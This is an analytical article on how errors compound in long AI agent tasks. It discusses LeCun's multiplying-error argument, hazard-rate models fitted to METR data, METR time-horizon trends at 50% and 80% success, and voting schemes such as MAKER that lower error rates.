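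DeepMind is well placed to collect this evidence because it maintains a public leaderboard and keeps 432 of the prompts private, so developers cannot easily train on them. But the evidence will be useful only if the questions stay the same. Until 15 December, DeepMind is running a competition with $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and Rojas expects the winning entries to shape later versions of the exam. Scores on those versions could stay flat even as models improved, as with any test rebuilt from models' failures.

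The Princeton study covers several generations of models, so its data could provide more evidence about a floor than its overall score does. Plotting the share of tasks each model completed in all five runs against its release date would show whether dependable success is becoming more common, and how quickly. METR's repeated runs can help answer the same question for longer tasks, where an agent has many more chances to go wrong.

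## Statistical models of how errors build up over long tasks

Some critics conclude that language models can never do long tasks unattended, because small chances of error compound over many steps. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if errors occur at random and are never corrected. Researchers spent much of 2026 arguing about whether agents fail this way.

### The argument from multiplying errors

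The best-known version comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Meta. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, started from the fact that a language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. Suppose each fragment has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n fragments is then correct with probability

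P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The same formula applies to any task made of steps, and the result depends enormously on e:

| Accuracy per step | Steps at which success falls to 50% | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |
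| 99.999% | 69,314 | 99% |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used this arithmetic to argue for optimism. A model with accuracy p per step can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% would barely change the score on a test of short questions, but it makes the feasible task about ten times longer. At high accuracy, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length. Scores on short questions can therefore seem to level off while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing exponentially.

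LeCun's formula describes a ceiling only if something stops the error rate e from falling, and the formula contains no such limit. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun also argued that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of what people will ask, but that the remaining questions are too varied to cover. That is a reasonable worry about unfamiliar requests, but it has little to do with length.

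The formula also depends on two assumptions about errors. The first is that they are independent and equally likely at every step. In the interview, LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". Most word fragments in an answer, such as the end of a long word, are easy to predict, while a few determine whether the answer is right. One mistake can also make the next more likely.

The other assumption is that a model never recovers from a mistake. In LeCun's version this is true by definition, because e is the chance of leaving the set of correct answers for good. If a model writes a wrong line and later corrects it, the final answer can still be right, so that line should not count toward e. This means e may be far lower than the chance of making a mistake.

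Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes testing LeCun's formula against a model that allows recovery. At each step, an agent on the right track leaves it with probability e, and an agent off the track returns with probability r. Over many steps, the chance of being on track approaches r/(r + e), instead of falling to zero as it does in LeCun's formula. If e is 1% and r is 10%, that chance is about 91%. Miranda suggests running the test on systems whose work can be checked rigorously, for example by a program that verifies each line of a proof, but reports no results.

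Recovering from errors seems to be partly separate from the ability to complete long chains of tasks. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) found that GPT-5 completed the longest chains and recovered from errors most often, but some smaller models recovered well even though they completed only moderately long chains. A model's error rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how far it will get.

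### A half-life measured in human time

LeCun's steps are fragments of text, which are hard to relate to a job. Ord's constant-hazard model uses the same mathematics but measures a task by the minutes a person would need to do it. The agent's 50% horizon then works like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

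The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon because the horizons at any two success rates p and q are related by

T_p / T_q = ln(p) / ln(q)

Under the same formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of it, and the 99.9% horizon is about one seven-hundredth.

Ord proposed that agents fail more often on longer tasks because these contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them ruins the whole task. This model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, using one adjustable number per agent instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50% horizon was 59 minutes, it predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. The two figures are close given how noisy the data were, but the fit was only by eye.

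People did not follow the pattern. METR's human testers succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant hazard would give them about a 0.4% chance on 12-hour tasks, which are eight times as long, but they succeeded at more than 20% of them. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but noted that the figures combined people of different ability, which could produce the same result.

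### Whether agents fail less often as they go on

Hamilton (2026) doubted that any hazard stays constant for long. In human life, for example, the risk of death is high in infancy, then low for decades. Hamilton reanalyzed METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying survival, which adds a number k for how the hazard changes. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

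success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The hazard stays constant over the task when k is 1, as in Ord's model, falls when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model and for people, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and people at about 0.37. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant-hazard hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, took about 0.6 as typical of AI agents. Here is what that would mean for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, calculated from the formula:

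| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 90% horizon | 1.5 hours | 26 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |
| Success on 40-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |

The agent with a falling hazard does better on very long tasks, but is much less dependable on short ones.

Neither column is well established. METR's usual S-shaped curve, the log-logistic, fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord found that it implied a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull's. This difference matters because the 99% horizon is the relevant one for much useful work. The two curves differ noticeably only where METR has little data, and Hamilton estimated that it could take 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell them apart at very low failure rates.

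### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

A more basic problem is that METR gives agents many separate tasks of different lengths and records only whether each attempt succeeds, not when it fails. Ruiqi Zhao, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that no amount of this kind of data can show that hazards fall within a task. Ord had raised the possibility in a 2025 footnote.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The hazard is constant within each task.

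| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Average predicted by one constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 49% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 24% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 6% |

Averaged across tasks, the agent's chance of failing falls from 30% in the first hour to about 12% in each hour after the fourth, but it does not fall this way within any single task. The agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so its successes on long tasks are almost all easy ones, which have a low chance of failure in every hour.

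*on economics of a s i agents*, a forum post, assumes that the hazard really falls during a task. It concludes that splitting a long plan among several agents is strictly worse than letting one agent retry, because each new agent starts again at the high initial hazard. If the apparent fall instead comes from a mixture of tasks, four agents that each do one hour of a task have the same chance of success as one agent that does all four hours.

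Differences in difficulty also affect horizons directly. When Moss (2026) modeled these differences explicitly in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, METR's 80% horizons changed by about a factor of ten.

### A test that uses repeated runs

Running the same task twice can distinguish a falling hazard from a mixture of easy and hard tasks. In the example above, the chance that two runs of a four-hour task both succeed is 43% for easy tasks and 0.4% for hard ones, or 22% on average. A single run of an eight-hour task has exactly the same chance of success because, with a constant hazard, two four-hour runs contain as much risk as one eight-hour run.

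If the hazard fell within each task, the second half of an eight-hour task would be safer than the first, so a single run would have to last more than eight hours to carry as much risk as two four-hour runs. If the hazard rose, the single run could be shorter than eight hours. In Zhao's model, an agent is as likely to succeed at both of two runs of length t as at one run of length 2^(1/k) × t. The multiplier is 2 for a constant hazard, more than 2 for a falling one and less than 2 for a rising one. It reaches its minimum of 1 if the agent either always or never completes each task, because a second run then adds no risk.

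Zhao applied this to METR's published runs. No model had a 95% interval entirely within the range for a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals were entirely within the range for a rising hazard. Converted into multipliers, the estimates ranged from about 1.2 to 1.35, and the highest upper limit was about 1.7. These estimates came from runs started at different times, so a shared fault, such as a server problem, was less likely to affect both.

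The newer data are less clear. Only five of the strongest models had enough runs from different times, and three of them gave the same result. When Zhao compared all runs, but only on tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten strongest models gave that result.

All of this holds only under conditions that METR's data cannot confirm:

- Runs of the same task succeed or fail independently, once the difficulty of the task is taken into account.
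- The mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.
- METR's choice of which tasks to repeat does not distort that mix.
- Success across tasks follows METR's S-shaped curve.
- A one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer task.

The last condition is especially doubtful. An eight-hour task may need an idea that no one-hour task needs, so it can be harder at every moment. Zhao accepts that the result could mean either that the hazard rises during a task or that difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs.

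Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI models. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the chances to fail grew in proportion to human minutes, difficulty would not stay nearly flat across a fifteenfold range. METR also had no usable human timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

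The safest conclusion from Zhao's work is that the evidence that persuaded Ord to change position neither establishes a falling hazard nor restores the case for a constant one. The small multipliers are still informative because they are closer to 1, the value for an agent that always or never completes a task, than to 2, the value for a constant hazard.

### Lengthening a task one step at a time

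Experiments can avoid these problems by making the same task longer. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any error was a failure to carry out instructions.

Most of the models got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error when it answered without reasoning first. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers when they did either task alone, so the difficulty was mainly in keeping track of the total while doing both.

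Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, contrary to LeCun's assumption. Sinha and colleagues scored each step by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically count again. To find out why accuracy fell, they rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to include a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

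When the conversation history contained no errors, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so conversation length was not their main problem. Their accuracy dropped as the share of inserted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this **self-conditioning**. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to produce a likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Making models larger did not remove the effect.

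Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or entirely wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The training may have made them favor a correct result over a likely continuation, or they may have seen fewer of their own mistakes because the setup removed their reasoning from earlier turns. Models that did not reason did better when all but the most recent turns were hidden. Asking models to recheck their work was much less effective, because the checks used up their available memory and sometimes contained new arithmetic errors. Voting between several attempts helped little.

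Reasoning also increased how many additions a model could do in one turn. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first, managed at most six, while DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100. The table below gives the longest lists that four leading models of 2025 could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column is calculated on the assumption that errors were independent and never corrected.

| | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied errors |
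|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

These results are strong evidence against the claim that long outputs are bound to fail without a major redesign. LeCun expected systems that can plan an answer before giving it to look extremely different from language models. GPT-5 works through a problem before answering, but it still writes one token at a time. If the error rate in this task has a floor, it is below about one error in 10,000 steps.

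The task is much simpler than real work, and a spreadsheet would do it perfectly. Sinha and colleagues also examined other researchers' notes on failed runs in three more realistic tests. They judged that something like self-conditioning played a part in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, the test of general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in a simulated household. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages depend on personal judgment about what counts as self-conditioning, but they suggest that the effect is common outside arithmetic, though not the main cause of failure.

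### A less encouraging experiment

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 10,664 runs by nine models. In three of the four tasks, the models followed a stream of instructions, such as updating account balances. In the fourth, an agent followed a hidden chain by calling a tool that revealed one link at a time. Mittal reports that exponential decline, the pattern in LeCun's formula, fit best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, and describes eventual collapse as a mathematical certainty.

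The results for the hidden chain fit that description poorly. These are the three models that did best at four links:

| | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

If the chance of error at each link is constant, doubling the number of links should square the success rate. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight links, so it should have succeeded about 76% of the time at 16, but it managed only 13%. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 67% to 27%, where a constant chance of error predicts 45%. The models do well up to some length and then fail abruptly, which looks more like reaching the limit of an ability than accumulating random errors. Every reported percentage is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from only 15 runs, but chance alone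 is very unlikely to explain the gap between 76% and 13%.

Mittal's other measurements also contradict a constant error rate. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered after their first error. For real benchmarks, Mittal gives an average reliability of 61% per step and projects 42% success on eight-step tasks, but a constant 61% would give only about 2% (0.61⁸). The higher figure could be another case of the mixture effect, caused by averaging over models and tasks with very different reliability.

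Shortening the models' memory made their performance decline faster, whereas it helped in the running-total experiment. This is probably because a running total contains everything needed for the next addition, while an agent in the middle of a less tidy task may need its earlier work. Developers therefore cannot rely on deleting old text to stop errors from spreading.

The study is weak evidence about current agents because its models date from 2024 and 2025, most are small, and none was a leading reasoning model. It does show that a model can score perfectly on short tasks and then do much worse on longer ones. A developer who tested Qwen2.5-72B only on chains of up to four links would have had no warning of the drop.

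### Random slips and tasks beyond a model's ability

Most failures in METR's data seem to come from tasks that a given model cannot do, and fewer from random slips. Zhao cites a count by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, with the model either succeeding every time or failing every time. If the runs were independent, about 60% would have been. GPT-5's record on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours fits this pattern, as it was consistent on about two-thirds of them. A missing tool or a faulty scoring program can also make every run fail, so unanimous failure does not prove that a model cannot do a task, but slips alone would not produce so many unanimous sets.

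Slips matter more in long, repetitive tasks where each step is easy, as in the running-total experiment. Even there, slips are not fully independent, because when models do not reason first, one mistake can make later ones more likely.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Checking each step, retrying and restarting from the last good result reduce slips, but retrying a task that the agent never completes only adds to the cost. For a task beyond the agent's ability, the options are to use a better model, supply the missing tool or information, or hand the task to a person.

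Timelines also depend on the balance between slips and inability. If slips dominated, firms could not hand over even familiar jobs until error rates were very low or checking was good. If inability dominates, an agent can already be dependable at some jobs while its average over all jobs of the same length is poor. Firms could then hand over one kind of task at a time, long before the 99% horizon for work in general reached a full day, provided they could tell in advance which tasks the agent can do.

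## How fast task length has grown at 50 and 80 per cent success

A curve of success against task length describes only one model. Timelines depend more on how fast the curve moves toward longer tasks from one model to the next. METR's measurements of this movement are the main evidence that agents are steadily improving, and Nguyen and Fithian credit the measurements with persuading many people that AI is advancing exponentially.

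### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It used 170 tasks that a program could score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster takes eight hours.

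The measurement has three steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where nobody's time is available, researchers estimate it.
2. Each AI agent attempts every task several times (about eight in the original study), and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
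3. For each agent, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve.

A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repetition doesn't make a task longer, so 1,000 one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

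The people whom METR times are also new to the work. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results were in line with what the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, a task that takes a newcomer an hour may take someone who already knows the code only 3 to 12 minutes.

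### The 2025 result

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By early 2025, o3's was about 110 minutes. Across the models in between, the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. This is important evidence against a high error floor. If newer models had only been succeeding by chance more often on hard tasks, their 80% horizons would have grown more slowly than their 50% horizons. Ord took the gap to be fourfold, or two doublings, and concluded that models would complete 80% of the time, 14 months later, the tasks they could complete half the time in 2025.

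Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs. In 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, the agent kept repeating an action that had already failed, compared with only 2 of 32 failures by o1. Failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16. The counts aren't fully comparable because o1 was failing at harder tasks, but they suggest that agents had become better at recovering from mistakes. The simple formula for compounding errors doesn't account for such recovery.

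Agents did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at similar rates on both.

### A faster pace since 2024

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of the 31. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new estimates, put recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

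In January, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, forecast a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The longest horizon at the time was Claude Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, was well ahead of expectations at about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks hard enough to show the model's limit. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

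METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, addresses this problem by adding more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months and reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

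A 40-hour week is presumably the 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is five to ten times shorter, it is between four and eight hours. The slowdown predicted in the forum post has not appeared so far. In Kwa and colleagues' original trend, the horizon reaches one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it would reach one working month around mid-2027.

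The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR's stronger testers tended to get the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

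Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task length between two and 30 minutes. This would have made growth look fast while models were crossing that range, but the leading models' 50% horizons had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so it does not explain the recent speed-up either.

The fast pace applies mainly to work that a program can check, which is also where reinforcement learning is easiest to use. METR's update included tasks that depend on judgment and give little quick feedback. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These ratings cannot be converted into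 a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Horizons on real work inside AI companies also seem to be far shorter. Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they are shorter by a factor of 33 at OpenAI.

### Whether the gap between 50% and 80% has widened

In METR's published figures, the 80% horizon seems to be falling behind the 50% horizon. The GPT-5 row uses METR's results as quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

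| | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 11 |

METR derives the 50 and 80 per cent horizons from the same fitted curve, so the ratio between them depends only on the curve's slope, β. The ratio is always 4^(1/β), which is four when β = 1 and about ten when β = 0.6. Its apparent near-tripling in a year therefore reflects a change in one fitted number. A real increase of that size would mean that reliability was improving much more slowly than the headline trend.

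The data do not determine that number precisely. In a March 2026 note, METR explains that its curve makes success on very short tasks almost certain, yet models occasionally fail them. A steep curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon.

METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only added successes. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon dropped from about 11 to just over four.

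Other choices affect the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons almost as much. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizons at 14.5 hours for 50% success and 63 minutes for 80%, a ratio of 14, before it corrected a mistake in the fitting. For recent models, fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raises the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Errors in the human timings probably exaggerate the gap too. METR's very tentative correction cuts the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raises their 80% horizons by about 20%, which would bring Opus 4.6's ratio down to around six, at the top of the 2025 range.

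The best evidence on whether the gap is widening comes from testing how well different curves predict results left out of the fitting. In METR's comparison, the best-predicting curve used one slope for all models. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope beat separate ones, and they improved the predictions further by letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time. Without that change, a shared slope gives every model the same ratio between its 50 and 80 per cent task lengths by construction, so it cannot prove that the gap is constant. But giving each model its own slope, which produces the widening in the table, made the predictions worse, so the widening is probably mostly noise.

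Nguyen and Fithian's curve even suggests that the ratio between a model's 50 and 80 per cent horizons could shrink. Difficulty rises only slightly between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30, so the ratio should be largest when that range lies between the two horizons. Both of Opus 4.6's horizons are already longer than 30 minutes.

Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of just over an hour is close to the 50% horizon that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a year earlier, so going from 50% to 80% success on one-hour tasks took about 12 months. If the alternative curves are right and Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was two hours, GPT-5 has the closest 50% horizon, and the lag was six months. Both lags are shorter than the 14 months Ord projected.

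### The delay for each further nine

The table applies the constant-hazard ratios, which are probably a little optimistic, to the 2025 doubling time and the current one.

| Success rate | Times shorter than the 50% horizon | Doublings needed | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 | 1.6 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.7 | 19 months | 10 months |
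| 99% | 69 | 6.1 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 693 | 9.4 | 66 months | 34 months |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 12.8 | 89 months | 46 months |

Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes 3.3 doublings of task length, or about 23 months at the 2025 pace and 12 months at the current one. If models can now complete week-long tasks half the time, they would complete them 99% of the time around September 2028 and 99.9% a year later. At the 2025 pace, they would not reach 99% until mid-2030.

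METR's own curve gives longer delays. With a fourfold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, the 99% horizon is 99 times shorter than the 50% horizon and trails it by 24 months at the current pace. With a tenfold gap, it is about 2,000 times shorter and trails by 40 months. Uncertainty about the slope therefore changes the estimated delay by more than a year, even if everyone agrees on the doubling time.

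Some useful kinds of reliability may arrive sooner. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría of the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four. That length was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. At the current pace, this is a lag of only four or five months. It would have been four times shorter if all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the hazard were constant. The gap is smaller because agents succeed at some tasks nearly every time.

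All these figures are based on the assumption that the horizon at every success rate keeps doubling, with higher rates reaching a given task length later. With an error floor, that assumption would be false for the highest success rates. If one attempt in 100 failed at random, however short the task, the 80% horizon would barely change and would keep doubling, but the 99.5% horizon would stay at zero because agents could not reach 99.5% on any task. The matching growth at 50% and 80% is therefore strong evidence against a floor near 20% on tasks like METR's, but almost no evidence against a floor of 1%.

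We cannot tell from METR's data whether there is such a low floor. In its March note, METR tried a curve that caps success at 99.5%, a figure loosely based on research in which people fail at one in 100 to one in 200 trivial tasks. The capped curve predicted unseen results about as well as the uncapped one. If the cap were real, models could still reach 99% success but not 99.9%, and the last two rows of the table would never come true.

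Kwa and colleagues did not think they could confidently measure even a 95% horizon, so the delays for 99% and above are extrapolated from the results at 50% and 80%. At that level, broken tasks could also be mistaken for a minimum error rate in the models, since faulty scoring in just three of the 228 tasks would limit a perfect agent to 98.7%.

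## Systems that catch and correct a model's errors

METR's time horizons come from single attempts by one agent, but a developer can have several agents attempt the same step and compare their answers, or run the work through a checker before using it. Phone networks and computer memory depend on this kind of error correction because individual bits often get lost or flipped. So even if a model's error rate can't fall below some level, a system built from that model may have a lower one.

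### Voting on each step

A model that gets 1% of steps wrong completes 1,000 steps in a row correctly only about 0.004% of the time. If the model makes three independent attempts at each step and the system uses the majority answer, the vote fails only when at least two attempts are wrong. The probability of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03% per step. The system then completes all 1,000 steps correctly about 74% of the time, or about 99% of the time with five attempts per step.

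| Attempts per step | Error rate after voting, if errors are independent | Success on 1,000 steps, if errors are independent | Success on 1,000 steps, if every attempt shares a tenth of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 74% | 29% |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 37% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 99.97% | 37% |

When errors are independent, two more attempts per step cut the error rate about thirtyfold, which gains a nine far sooner than waiting a year for better models. In the last column, every attempt fails on the same one step in 1,000, and the remaining errors are independent. Extra votes then stop helping at 37%, because they cannot fix those shared failures. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for models whose errors tend to fall on the same cases, with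 some error remaining however large the committee is.

Voting can also lower accuracy. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong attempts agree with each other, a majority vote is right only 35% of the time with three attempts and 32% with five. *DIANOIA* (2026), a paper on combining agents, reports this effect on hard problems. It also found that voting among five attempts added only two points on a programming test, because correct programs can look different and so don't count as votes for the same answer.

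### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes up to 63 moves, but almost always failed with more.

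The system, called MAKER, uses a fresh agent for each move. The agent receives the previous move, the current position of the disks and a written strategy, and returns one move and the resulting position. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, old mistakes made new ones more likely. That cannot happen in MAKER because the agent doesn't receive the earlier history.

MAKER keeps collecting answers to a step until one of them has k more votes than any other. If each attempt is right with probability p, and all wrong attempts agree (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

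1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training, which made on the order of one error per 1,000 moves. On its own, it would have made roughly 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. With k set to 3, the formula gives about one wrong decision per billion moves.

MAKER also discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or in the wrong format, and asks again. Meyerson and colleagues found that badly formatted replies, which many systems try to repair, often came from confused reasoning. Once a reply passed about 700 tokens, its chance of being wrong rose to around 10%.

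The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It needed at least three replies per move, or more than three million in total, but the cost per move grows slowly with the length of the task. If the model makes one error per 1,000 moves, raising k from 3 to 4 would be enough for a billion moves and would add about a third to the cost of each. Reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more for this puzzle.

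The savings depend on voting after every move, because two agents that each make many moves before a vote rarely produce identical lists of moves. For a model with a 1% error rate and the same k, the paper's formula gives a cost per move about 2.7 times as high with 100 moves between votes as with one, and about 23,000 times as high with 1,000.

Even here, the errors were not fully independent. Step 10,241 took 18 votes to settle. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. In an earlier trial that ran the same 10,000 steps twice, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than the one or two expected by chance. Discarding suspicious replies removed some of these cases. A developer who relies on voting therefore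 cannot rule out rare shared errors with a small test.

The main limit of the experiment is that the prompt contained the method. Every move had one right answer, everything an agent needed fitted in a few lines, and a short conventional program solves the puzzle perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues claim success only at carrying out a plan, which they distinguish from having the insight to make one. Cognizant's own account of the work, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), also describes it as executing a known plan. In a smaller experiment, agents decided how to split up multiplication problems. With enough votes, they solved all the five-digit problems and 95% of the six-digit ones, though multiplication also has a well-known method.

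The result is very strong evidence that an error rate of one in 1,000 does not rule out long, error-free work, but much weaker evidence about jobs where the hard part is working out the steps.

### Errors that different models share

Using models from different companies can make errors more independent, but only partly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Across 349 models on a second leaderboard, the figure was 42% instead of 13%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

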